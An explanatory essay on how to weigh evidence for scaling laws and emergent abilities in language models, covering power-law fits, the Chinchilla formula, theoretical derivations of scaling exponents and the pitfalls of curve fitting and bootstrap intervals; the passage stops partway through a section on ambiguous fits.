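# Standards of evidence for claims about scaling laws and emergent abilities in AI

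## What are scaling laws and emergent abilities, and what can count as evidence for them?

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size or to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. An emergent ability, in the definition that started the debate, is one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Both ideas come mainly from work on language models, programs that learn to predict text, and people use both to argue about models that nobody has built yet. How reliable these arguments are depends on the kind of evidence behind them.

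### Measuring size and performance

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data by the number of tokens, D.

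The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token. The standard measure of this error, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, 0.25 gives 1.39, and 1 gives zero. Researchers measure loss on text held out from training because a model could do well on its training text by memorising it.

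Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That makes about six operations per parameter per token, so C is roughly 6 × N × D. One version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 13 billion parameters and took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train. Dividing that total by six and by 13 billion gives about 300 billion tokens.

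Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not directly measure whether a model can add. To test that, researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's answers into a score. The choice of metric can change the score considerably. Suppose the item is 347 + 285 and the model answers 642 instead of 632. Exact match, a metric that gives credit only if the whole answer is right, scores this as zero, while a metric that counts correct digits scores it as two thirds.

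### What the power law means

The simplest scaling law for model size is

L = E + A / N^a

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. E is the irreducible loss, the level the curve approaches as N grows without limit if data is plentiful. It cannot be zero for natural language, because nobody can be certain which word follows "she opened the". The coefficient A sets how much loss remains above E at a given size, and its value depends on details such as how the researchers split text into tokens. The exponent a sets how fast that remainder shrinks as N grows. If N grows tenfold, the part of the loss above E falls by a factor of 10^a, whether the model grows from one million parameters to ten million or from one billion to ten billion.

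The formula has the same form when data or compute replaces N. For compute, Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.05, using a version without an irreducible loss term. Doubling compute then multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which is a reduction of roughly 3.4 percent. A tenfold increase lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Halving it would take twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute. Small exponents are typical in this field. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, also puts the gain from each doubling of model size or data at only a few percent.

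For a given exponent, extra compute lowers the total loss by a smaller percentage when part of that loss is irreducible. In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. Doubling the compute reduces only the remaining 1.3, by 3.4 percent, so the total falls to about 2.96, a drop of 1.5 percent.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which researchers usually call the Chinchilla study after the model it produced, gave model size (N) and data (D) separate terms in its equation for loss (L): L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. It recommended a different split of the compute budget between size and data than Kaplan and colleagues did, although both studies used power laws.

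### The two claims

One claim is that performance improves predictably with scale. Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2020, after training models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. In their fit for model size, each doubling multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

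The other claim is that some abilities appear abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that such abilities cannot be predicted simply by extending the trend from smaller models. One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. For LaMDA, a Google language model, the rise came at 68 billion. Other definitions exist, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that improves steadily under a finer metric should still count as emergent.

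Both claims can be true at once, because loss averages over all text while an arithmetic score covers one task. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do. They compared it to economic growth, which is smooth in aggregate but doesn't show which technologies produced it.

A developer who trusts scaling laws can fit a curve to small, cheap runs and use it to decide how to spend a large training budget, but will waste much of that budget if the trend changes at larger scale. If dangerous abilities can appear as abruptly as three-digit addition did in GPT-3, safe results from today's models are weak evidence that the next, larger model will be safe.

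### Proofs, fits and benchmark scores

Three kinds of evidence turn up in arguments about scaling, and they support different conclusions.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives a short example. Suppose that a learning problem breaks up into many components of decreasing importance, that the error left after learning the first m of them is at most proportional to m^(−r), and that n training examples are enough to learn about n^g components. Then the loss above its floor is at most proportional to n^(−rg). With r = 1 and g = 1/2, a hundred times as much data lowers that bound tenfold. The proof does not show that English text breaks up in this way or that a neural network learns the components in order of importance, and Zhao presents the result as a possible mechanism,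 not as a theorem about language models.

Other starting points also lead to a power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling through a chain of theorems that starts from Zipf's law, which relates how often a word occurs to its frequency rank. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives power laws from a model of how structure arises in data. Observing a power law therefore does not show which explanation is correct. Emergent abilities have less mathematical theory behind them. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), which attempts to supply some, describes existing approaches as predominantly empirical.

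The Chinchilla researchers fitted their formula by training many models, recording the size, amount of training data and final loss of each, and searching for the five numbers (E, A, α, B and β) that brought the formula's losses closest to the recorded ones. They compared logarithms of the losses and used an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs. A good fit summarizes the runs compactly and supports estimates for sizes in between. It does not identify the cause of the trend, and closeness to the data is weak evidence that the trend continues. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this with the Chinchilla formula, which described its own full dataset well. When the paper's researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict larger runs they had held back, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

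A benchmark score records what one model did on particular items, with particular prompts, under a particular metric. A high score on fresh items can show that the model is able to do the task in that format, but not how it does the task or how well it would do on other items. Low scores are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, even at 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a benchmark of word meaning, when its prompt included one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, then beat chance without the significant architectural change they had recommended. GPT-3's score was accurate for GPT-3, but it was a mistake to treat it as evidence about a whole class of models.

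### One sentence, four readings

People on every side of this debate might accept the sentence "Larger models will do better at arithmetic," but what evidence would support it depends on how one interprets it.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) gives a theorem about scaling whose assumptions could apply to arithmetic. It assumes that a problem takes several reasoning steps and that the chance of getting step i right is exp(−c_i × N^(−α_i)), which approaches 1 as model size N grows. The model must get every step right, so its chance of solving the problem is the product of the chances for the steps. This product also rises with N, but if the exponents differ between steps, it improves more slowly at large N than the law for a single step would suggest. A companion theorem changes one assumption. It supposes that the model contains several alternative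 circuits, or internal mechanisms, for the task, and that success depends on whichever is best. Improvement then speeds up instead. The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Finding out which applies to addition in a real model requires measuring the steps and finding the circuits.

As a fitted trend, a scaling claim about arithmetic describes only the models tested, whose accuracy rose with size along a particular curve. The evidence is a set of runs and a formula that closely fits their results. A plain power law fits poorly when scores stay flat and then rise sharply. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) therefore introduced a formula that joins power-law segments with smooth bends, and reports that it captures the delayed, sharp turn found in arithmetic. But each bend lets the formula fit more shapes, so fitting a jump already in the data doesn't show that the jump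 could have been predicted from the small models alone. The paper also reports accurate extrapolation, but that is a claim about forecasting and needs a separate test.

A forecast predicts how a model not included in the fit will perform. For example, a researcher might predict that a model with ten times the compute of the largest one so far will get between 60 and 75 percent of these sums right. The test is to train the larger model and measure its score, preferably after writing the prediction down. GPT-3 shows how extrapolation can fail. Anyone who had only the versions below 13 billion parameters would have seen near-zero scores and naturally have predicted the same for larger versions.

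Read as an observation, the sentence means only that certain larger models outscored certain smaller ones. The scores are enough to support that if the items, prompts and metric are reported with them, but they don't show that size caused the difference. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, the collection of over 200 tests that also supplied the arithmetic example, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near it. Wei and colleagues mention better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. The shape of a rise is also hard to judge from a few points. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-shaped curve can look like a sudden break.

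### Why the word "law" settles nothing

Calling a fitted formula a law doesn't prove it or make its forecasts reliable. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, is an accepted law, yet it fails when the force is too large. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) groups neural scaling laws with Hooke's, Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people found in measurements first and explained later. The paper is optimistic about theory in general, but it acknowledges that nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. Zhao urges care with the word "law" because scaling laws describe a controlled family of experiments and are useful only while the architecture, data mixture, training method, tokenizer and evaluation stay comparable.

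Kaplan and colleagues likened their equations to the ideal gas law, but wrote that without a theory it was difficult to say when to trust them. They also found that the equations eventually contradict each other. With enough compute, the law for compute predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows, because their recipe adds data so slowly. The two curves cross at roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of the laws must fail by that point.

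## What have mathematical proofs shown about scaling?

Researchers have derived power laws from several quite different sets of assumptions. Two of the derivations are short enough to follow in full. The one about counting assumes no power law, while the one about skills starts from a power law in the data.

### Counting next words

Suppose that the next word in a text depends only on the current word. A learner could then predict the next word by counting which words followed the current one in the training text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, calculate how fast such a learner's loss falls as the training text gets longer.

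One row of the table is like a loaded die. Say outcome i has probability p_i and the learner sees D rolls. Its estimate of p_i is the fraction of rolls that came up i. This estimate is right on average, and its variance is p_i(1 − p_i)/D. Errors in either direction raise the cross-entropy. For small errors the expected increase is the variance divided by 2p_i, which is (1 − p_i)/(2D). The probabilities add up to 1, so summing over all V outcomes gives

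expected loss = E + (V − 1)/(2D) + terms of order 1/D²

Here E is the loss of someone who knows the die's weights exactly. For a six-sided die, the extra loss after D rolls is 5/(2D), which is 0.025 after 100 rolls and 0.0025 after 1,000.

In the full table, a rare word has few examples, so its row is inaccurate, but the learner also uses that row less often. The two effects cancel in the 1/D term, so the total is E + B/D plus smaller terms, where B is half the number of probabilities the learner is free to set. The exponent is 1 whatever the word frequencies are.

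The derivation assumes a finite vocabulary, a next word that depends only on the current one, and a learner that estimates probabilities by counting. It also needs smoothing, which gives unseen words a small probability, because a single word with an estimated probability of zero would make the loss infinite. The text must also be long enough for the 1/D² terms to be negligible, an assumption that fits real text poorly. The coefficient of those terms contains a sum of 1/p_i, so rare word pairs make it very large. The web text that Barkeshli and colleagues used had about 130 million distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens, over 100 million of which appeared only a handful of times.

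### Learning skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the idea that a model's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, each of which it has either learned or not. Continuing a sequence of numbers could be one such skill. Rank the skills from most to least often needed, and suppose that predictions need skill k with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A model that has learned the n commonest skills still does badly on predictions that need the others. Its loss above the floor is proportional to the combined frequency of skills n+1, n+2 and so on. Approximating that sum by an integral gives

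loss above the floor ∝ n^−a

With a = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in n, from 100 skills to 10,000, cuts the remaining loss by a factor of 100^0.5, or ten. The share of predictions that need an unlearned skill drops from about 7.7 percent to 0.77 percent.

Relating skills to parameters or data requires further assumptions. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size N, and the exponent for model size is also a. If a model has to see a skill used a fixed number of times before learning it, n grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the exponent for data is a/(1+a). When a = 0.5, the exponent for data is one third, so the same tenfold cut takes a thousand times as much data.

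The result also requires that skills be independent of each other, that models learn them strictly in order of frequency, that each prediction depend on at most one skill, and that learning any skill lower the loss on its predictions by the same amount. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. When Michaud and colleagues replaced the last one with two alternatives, one again gave a power law and the other a power law with a small logarithmic correction. They thought their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces.

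They also built an artificial task whose data satisfy the frequency assumption. It has 500 subtasks, each of which is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 is odd or even, and the subtask frequencies follow a power law with a = 0.4. Small networks trained on it showed power laws in parameters, data and training steps, but the exponents differed from the predicted ones. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured exponent was 0.45, because the networks learned many subtasks faster than the theory assumes.

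The evidence is thinner for language models. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.083 in a fit that left out the irreducible loss. If the theory holds, skill frequencies should fall with an exponent of 1.083. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 confident, correct predictions from the smallest Pythia model and grouped them by how similarly they depended on the model's parameters. Treating each group as a skill, they measured an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The same method gave about 1.1 on the artificial task, where the true value was 1.4, so it is too imprecise to distinguish this theory from many others.

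### The spectrum and dimension of the data

An older derivation of a power law uses linear regression. Data usually vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, and the list of these variances, from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum. Regression learns the high-variance directions first. If the spectrum falls off as a power law, the error from the directions not yet learned can also fall as a power law, much like the error from the unlearned skills above. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, credits Bordelon and colleagues with deriving this in 2020 for kernel regression, which is linear regression on inputs that a fixed function has transformed. Infinitely wide neural networks behave like kernel regression in one theoretical limit, but networks that change their internal features during training do not.

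The number of features represents model size. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) passes artificial data through random features and finds that the number of features or the number of data points, whichever is smaller, controls how much of the spectrum follows the power law. This fits the observation that enlarging a model stops helping when there is too little data. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) works out how the spectrum changes when random projections and a nonlinear function transform the data.

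*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) relates the scaling exponent to the intrinsic dimension of the data, d, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. A photograph may have a million pixels, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. If D data points fill a d-dimensional region evenly, neighbouring points are about D^(−1/d) apart. If the loss between points grows with the fourth power of that distance, it falls as D^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan predict the same exponent, about 4/d, for model size. The exponent is then 0.5 when d is 8 and 0.1 when d is 40. They tested this by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks, which let them vary d and measure it separately from the exponent.

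*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) finds a close connection between the dimension of the data and the spectrum, so the two routes may partly describe the same mechanism in different terms. The paper separately treats the "variance-limited" regime, which includes the counting result. In this regime, the loss approaches a limit with an exponent of 1 because random fluctuations average out.

### Superposition

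A language model represents each token as a vector of m numbers, where m is the model's width. At most m vectors can all be perpendicular to each other in m dimensions, but a model with a width of a few thousand has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, so some of their vectors must overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions, with some overlap between them, is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that this overlap is an important source of the scaling law for model size.

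Part of their argument is a theorem from 1974. Among v vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must have an overlap (the absolute value of their dot product) of at least √((v − m)/(m(v − 1))). When v is much larger than m, this is about 1/√m. Overlap lets one feature's signal leak into another's, and the resulting error is proportional to the square of the leak, and so to 1/m. Doubling the width m should therefore halve this part of the loss, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of 1.

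To test the idea, they trained a small network to compress and reconstruct 10,240 artificial features, and adjusted the training rule to produce weak or strong superposition. Under weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. Under strong superposition, the exponent stayed close to 1 whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. The exponent rose above 1 only when the frequencies were very uneven.

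Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and got an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This is close to 1, but differs from it by more than twice the stated uncertainty. Both exponents are for width, so they can't be compared directly with exponents for parameter count. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grows roughly as the 2.5th power of width, so an exponent of 1 in width would be about 0.4 in parameter count, compared with the fitted value of 0.35.

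Liu and colleagues also measured the overlap between token vectors inside the models and found that its mean square fell roughly as 1/m. This is better evidence than another loss curve, because it measures part of the proposed mechanism directly. But vectors pointing in random directions would show the same 1/m, so the measurement doesn't establish that overlap drives the loss. They acknowledge that they have not rigorously solved even their small network. That network also lacks the transformer layers that process context in a language model, and they assume that the loss from those layers shrinks at a similar rate.

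### Power laws from data that contain none

Many of these explanations assume a power law in the data and derive one in the loss. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data, using transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

The training data comes from a random graph with 8,192 nodes and 53,292 links, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being linked. A walker starts at one node and repeatedly moves to a neighbour, with each neighbour equally likely to be chosen. The sequence of visited nodes serves as the text, with each node as a token, and the transformer predicts the next node. Nothing in this data follows a power law. Most nodes have close to the average of 13 links, and correlations along the walk decay exponentially.

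The loss still followed power laws. The average exponent was 1.03 for model size, with the amount of data held fixed, and 0.75 for the amount of data, with model size held fixed. The researchers repeated the experiment on other graphs, on sequences that reproduce the frequencies of token pairs in web text, and on the web text itself.

| Training sequences | Power laws in the data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
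|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | None | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | None | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Graph with a few highly connected nodes, 8,192 nodes | Yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Token pairs from web text | Yes | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Web text | Yes | 0.50 | 0.41 |

One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is necessary. The researchers built the data without power laws, so that part of the counterexample is secure, but it is less certain that the loss follows a power law. For the 8,192-node graph, a power law fitted the loss with about 7 times less squared error than an exponential curve as model size varied, and 24 times less as the amount of data varied. But an exponential is only one alternative. Barkeshli and colleagues also report that their fitted values changed with the range of runs they included,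 and that the random-graph results depended on a careful search over training settings.

The counting derivation refutes the strictest form of the claim, because it yields E + B/D from any fixed table of probabilities. The measured exponent of 0.75 counts against a weaker form, which treats an exponent of 1 as the trivial case and holds that only other exponents need a power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues attribute roughly this weaker view to a 2021 paper by Marcus Hutter. The measured exponent also shows that the transformers did not simply improve at the rate a counting learner would.

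*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) provides another counterexample. It models training as crossing a series of barriers and assumes that barrier heights follow an exponential distribution. If the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height, the crossing times follow a power law, even though neither assumption includes a power law.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that power laws might develop in a transformer's internal activations even when the data have none, and then drive the loss, but they did not measure this. Their results also do not show that the power laws in real language are irrelevant to how language models scale. The sequences built from token pairs, which do contain power laws, gave the clearest fits.

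### What would tell the mechanisms apart

These mechanisms cannot all be the main cause of the same curve. If a model gains separate skills one at a time, its loss on a single prediction should drop in steps. If it approximates a smooth function more and more closely, the loss should fall gradually. Both mechanisms produce a power law when the loss is averaged over many predictions, so a good fit to the average cannot show which one is responsible.

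A fitted exponent doesn't settle the matter either. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fitted exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data to its MIST chemistry models. It interpreted the first as a sign that the networks were wide enough to act like linear models on random features, and the second as a clue to the dimension of the data. By the 4/d rule, that dimension would be about seven. But the sequences built from token pairs gave nearly the same exponents, 0.98 and 0.55, and Barkeshli and colleagues note that discrete tokens have no obvious dimension of this kind.

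Researchers can learn more by changing a condition for which the theories make different predictions. If skill or feature frequencies fall exponentially instead of as a power law, the skills model predicts that the power law in the loss will disappear, while the theory of strong superposition predicts that it will remain, with an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues tested this in their small network and saw both outcomes, depending on the degree of superposition. The next step would be to repeat the test in full transformers and measure the overlap as well.

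The skills model also predicts that the exponent for data equals a/(1+a), where a is the exponent for model size. This gives 0.49 for the token-pair sequences, close to the measured 0.55, but 0.45 for the graph with highly connected nodes, far from the measured 0.74. Michaud and colleagues compared the formula with published exponents and found the data too messy to draw a conclusion, although Chinchilla's exponents were slightly closer to the formula than to a rival prediction that the two exponents are equal. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data, they got 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. These values fit the rival prediction much better, since the formula would require 0.26 for data.

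Other tests need new training runs. The superposition account ties part of the loss to width, so training models with equal parameter counts but different widths and depths would help isolate its effect. Testing the dimension account requires an estimate of d that doesn't come from the loss curve. For the skills model, Michaud and colleagues had only one run per size. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the steps recur at the same model size or are noise.

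### Labelling what someone has proved

Zhao labels results by their mathematical status because proofs, heuristics and measurements appear side by side in this literature. A theorem, lemma, proposition or corollary has exact hypotheses and a proof, either in Zhao's book or in the literature it cites. A proof sketch explains how the argument works but may omit technical conditions, constants or limiting steps. An informal statement summarises a result and leaves the exact formulation to the original source. Formulas marked "schematic" organise ideas and need not hold outside the stated model. Zhao distinguishes all of these from empirical laws, which are based on measurement, and from open research programmes.

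By these standards, the lower bound on overlap is a theorem, and the counting result could be one if someone spelled out the smoothing rule. The skills derivation is closer to a proof sketch, since it replaces a sum with an integral and treats the number of skills learned as only roughly proportional to model size. The exponents from the random graphs and the 0.91 for language models are empirical, and the argument connecting the 0.91 to overlap is still an open research programme.

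A label describes the proof but doesn't establish whether its hypotheses hold. To apply Zhao's proposition about components of decreasing importance to a language model, a researcher would first have to identify the components and count how many the model has learned at each scale.

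## When does a fitted curve support a scaling law?

Nearly every scaling law that developers use comes from fitting a curve to the losses of a series of small models, known as a scaling ladder. Losses from a well-run ladder fall smoothly, so many formulas will match them closely. A close match is good evidence for a scaling law only if the same runs are also evidence against the other formulas. A forecast also requires the formula to hold for runs outside the fit.

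### How the usual fit works

The most common choice is the Chinchilla formula, with an irreducible loss E and separate terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The formula can only hold over a limited range. As D approaches zero, the predicted loss grows without limit, but a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only about 10.8. At a fixed D, the predicted loss always falls as N grows, but a network much too large for its dataset can overfit and get worse on new text.

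Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the standard way to find the five numbers E, A, a, B and b. For each run, take the logarithm of the loss that the formula predicts and subtract the logarithm of the observed loss. The result is the residual, z. A residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is about 1 percent too high. The Huber loss then turns each residual into a penalty:

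penalty = z²/2 if |z| is at most δ

penalty = δ(|z| − δ/2) if |z| is greater than δ

The usual value of δ is 0.001. The penalty grows with the square of the error for small errors, as in ordinary least squares, and roughly in proportion to the error for larger ones. Residuals of 0.01 and 0.1 get penalties of 0.0000095 and 0.0000995, so the larger error counts about ten times as much. Under least squares it would count a hundred times as much, and one failed run could pull the whole curve towards it. The average penalty over all runs is the fitting loss, which is separate from the language model's loss on text.

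No equation gives the best five numbers directly, so a computer starts from a guess and adjusts it repeatedly to reduce the fitting loss. The usual program, L-BFGS, chooses each step from the slope of the loss and how that slope changed over recent steps. It is a local optimiser, so it stops at a minimum near its starting point, and a lower one may exist elsewhere. To reduce this risk, the Chinchilla researchers ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points, with five values for the logarithm of E, six each for the logarithms of A and B, and five for each exponent. They kept the result with the lowest fitting loss.

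This procedure returns one set of five numbers. It does not show how far the fit is from the best possible one, or whether very different numbers would have fitted almost as well.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

A power law with no irreducible loss is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers often present a straight-looking graph as evidence of a power law. A worked example shows how little that establishes. Suppose that data are unlimited and the true law, with illustrative constants, is

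L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34

The loss is then 2.46 at 10^8 parameters, 2.04 at 10^9 and 1.85 at 10^10. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these three losses gives an exponent of 0.062, less than a fifth of the true 0.34. The line still appears to fit well, since it accounts for 97 percent of the variation in log loss and is never wrong by more than about 3 percent. But it has no floor, so beyond about 34 billion parameters it predicts losses below 1.69, which no model can reach.

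The residuals give some warning, because the line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. On a ladder with many runs, that pattern would be unlikely to come from chance. The exponent also changes with the range fitted. It is 0.081 for the two smaller models and 0.043 for the two larger ones, whereas a power law without a floor would give the same exponent for both pairs.

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a summary of research on why loss follows power laws, attributes biased exponents in early fits to the assumption that the irreducible loss was zero. Michaud and colleagues made this assumption when they estimated an exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same six models with an irreducible loss included, the exponent nearly doubled and the mean squared error fell by almost a factor of ten. The larger exponent also affects the test of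 the skills theory, because it raises the predicted exponent for skill frequencies from 1.083 to roughly 1.16.

Subtracting an estimate of the floor, E, before drawing the line helps only if the estimate is very accurate. In the worked example, subtracting 1.74 instead of 1.69 gives an exponent of 0.41, and subtracting 1.64 gives 0.30. An error of 3 percent in E therefore moves the exponent by 0.04 to 0.07. It is safer to fit E and the exponent together and expect a curved graph.

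### Testing against rival curves

Including a floor does not show that the rest of the curve is a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues ask how accurate power-law fits are, citing a 2009 paper by Clauset and colleagues. They compare each of their fits with an exponential curve, y = p + q × e^(−cx). Both forms have three adjustable numbers, so neither is more flexible.

With only three runs, the comparison is useless. The exponential 1.852 + 0.697 × e^(−1.29N/10^9) matches all three losses in the worked example to two decimal places, just as the true formula does. A fourth run at 3.2 billion parameters would help, since the true loss there is 1.93 and the exponential gives 1.86. Larger runs would separate the curves more clearly:

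| Parameters | True formula | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^8 (fitted) | 2.46 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| 10^9 (fitted) | 2.04 | 2.11 | 2.04 |
| 10^10 (fitted) | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| 10^11 (predicted) | 1.76 | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| 10^12 (predicted) | 1.72 | 1.37 | 1.85 |

Barkeshli and colleagues had many more runs, and the exponential consistently fit worse than the power law. For two-layer transformers trained on web text, the exponential's mean squared error was about 11 times the power law's as model size varied and 53 times as the amount of data varied. The corresponding factors were about 56 and 390 for sequences built from token pairs, and about 9 and 6 for four-layer transformers on web text. Barkeshli and colleagues describe the power law's advantage for data as a factor of 50 to 100 in every case, but the average errors they report for individual experiments give a range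 from about 6 to about 390.

These results are good evidence against an exponential approach to the floor, but not against curves that resemble a power law more closely. One such curve is the broken power law from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, which has smooth bends. An ordinary power law is a special case of it, so the best broken power law always fits a given set of runs at least as well as the best ordinary one, and a lower error on those runs is no reason to prefer it. The two have to be compared on runs not used for fitting, preferably larger ones, because a bend may lie beyond the largest fitted run.

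Barkeshli and colleagues also tested the Chinchilla formula against methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. They took the 245 runs that other researchers had recovered from the Chinchilla paper and dropped the five with the highest losses as probable training failures. They then fitted each method to 80 percent of the remaining runs and predicted the losses of the other 20 percent. Averaged over 20 random splits, a small neural network with N and D as inputs had about half the formula's mean squared error on the held-out runs. Kernel regression, which predicts each loss from similar runs, did about as well as the network. In one of their own experiments, the formula's error was 30 to 40 times that of either method.

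Part of the problem is that the full formula uses the same exponent for data at every model size. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve, E + B/D^b, to each size of Chinchilla model, the error was about a sixth of the full formula's, and b mostly ranged from 0.3 to 0.6. Separate curves have many more adjustable numbers, so some improvement was inevitable. Still, the result suggests that loss could follow a power law in data at each model size even if the full formula is wrong.

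Barkeshli and colleagues recommend replacing the formula with neural-network regression. This is reasonable for estimating losses between existing runs, which is what their test measures, since a random held-out 20 percent of the runs mostly lies among the other 80 percent. Beyond the largest run, the network has no floor or exponent to constrain its predictions. Even near the edges of the tested range, they found its estimates of the best model size unreliable and often had to cut off the ends by hand.

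### Seeds and bootstrap intervals

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed end with different losses. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found reports of up to 3.5 percent variation between restarts of the same architecture. Noise that large could hide the curvature in the worked example, where the straight line is wrong by at most 3 percent. Repeating runs with several seeds shows how large the noise is, and so how large a residual must be to count against the formula. Most ladders have only one run at each setting. Barkeshli and colleagues trained three at each setting and used the best, which reduces the effect of a bad run but leaves the variation between runs out of the fit.

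A bootstrap interval estimates how much the fitted numbers would change if the noise had been different. Barkeshli and colleagues randomly keep or flip the sign of each residual from the fitted curve, add the residuals back to the curve to make an artificial dataset, and fit the formula again. If the curve gives 2.04 for a run and the observed loss was 2.05, the artificial loss is either 2.05 or 2.03. They do this 4,000 times and use the spread of the results, corrected for bias and skew, to set a 95 percent interval for each fitted number.

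Such an interval can be narrow and still exclude the true value. When the method is applied to the straight line in the worked example, it has only eight combinations of signs to try, and all of them give an exponent between 0.056 and 0.068, while the true exponent is 0.34. The bootstrap assumes the formula is correct and measures the effect of noise, so it cannot reveal that the formula lacks a floor. It also treats the range of runs as given, and Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals leave out the uncertainty from choosing that range. An optimiser that stops too early can narrow the interval further, as happened with one of the original Chinchilla estimates.

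### When near-equal fits disagree

Mlodozeniec, of the University of Cambridge, and Frei, of Google DeepMind, study two other sources of error that the standard procedure does not separate. The first is imperfect optimisation, where the program returns a fit noticeably worse than the best one. A more thorough search can correct this. The second is ambiguity in the data, where very different sets of parameter values fit almost as well as the best set. Better optimisation cannot remove this ambiguity, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, after a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman.

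To separate the two, Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible. It begins by rewriting the formula. For model size alone, the new form is

L = E + C × r^s, where s = ln(N/N_min)

N_min is the smallest model size in the ladder, C is the loss above the floor at that size, and r = e^(−a) is the factor by which the loss above the floor is multiplied each time N grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). The curves are the same as before, but now raising E, C or r never lowers the predicted loss for any run in the ladder.

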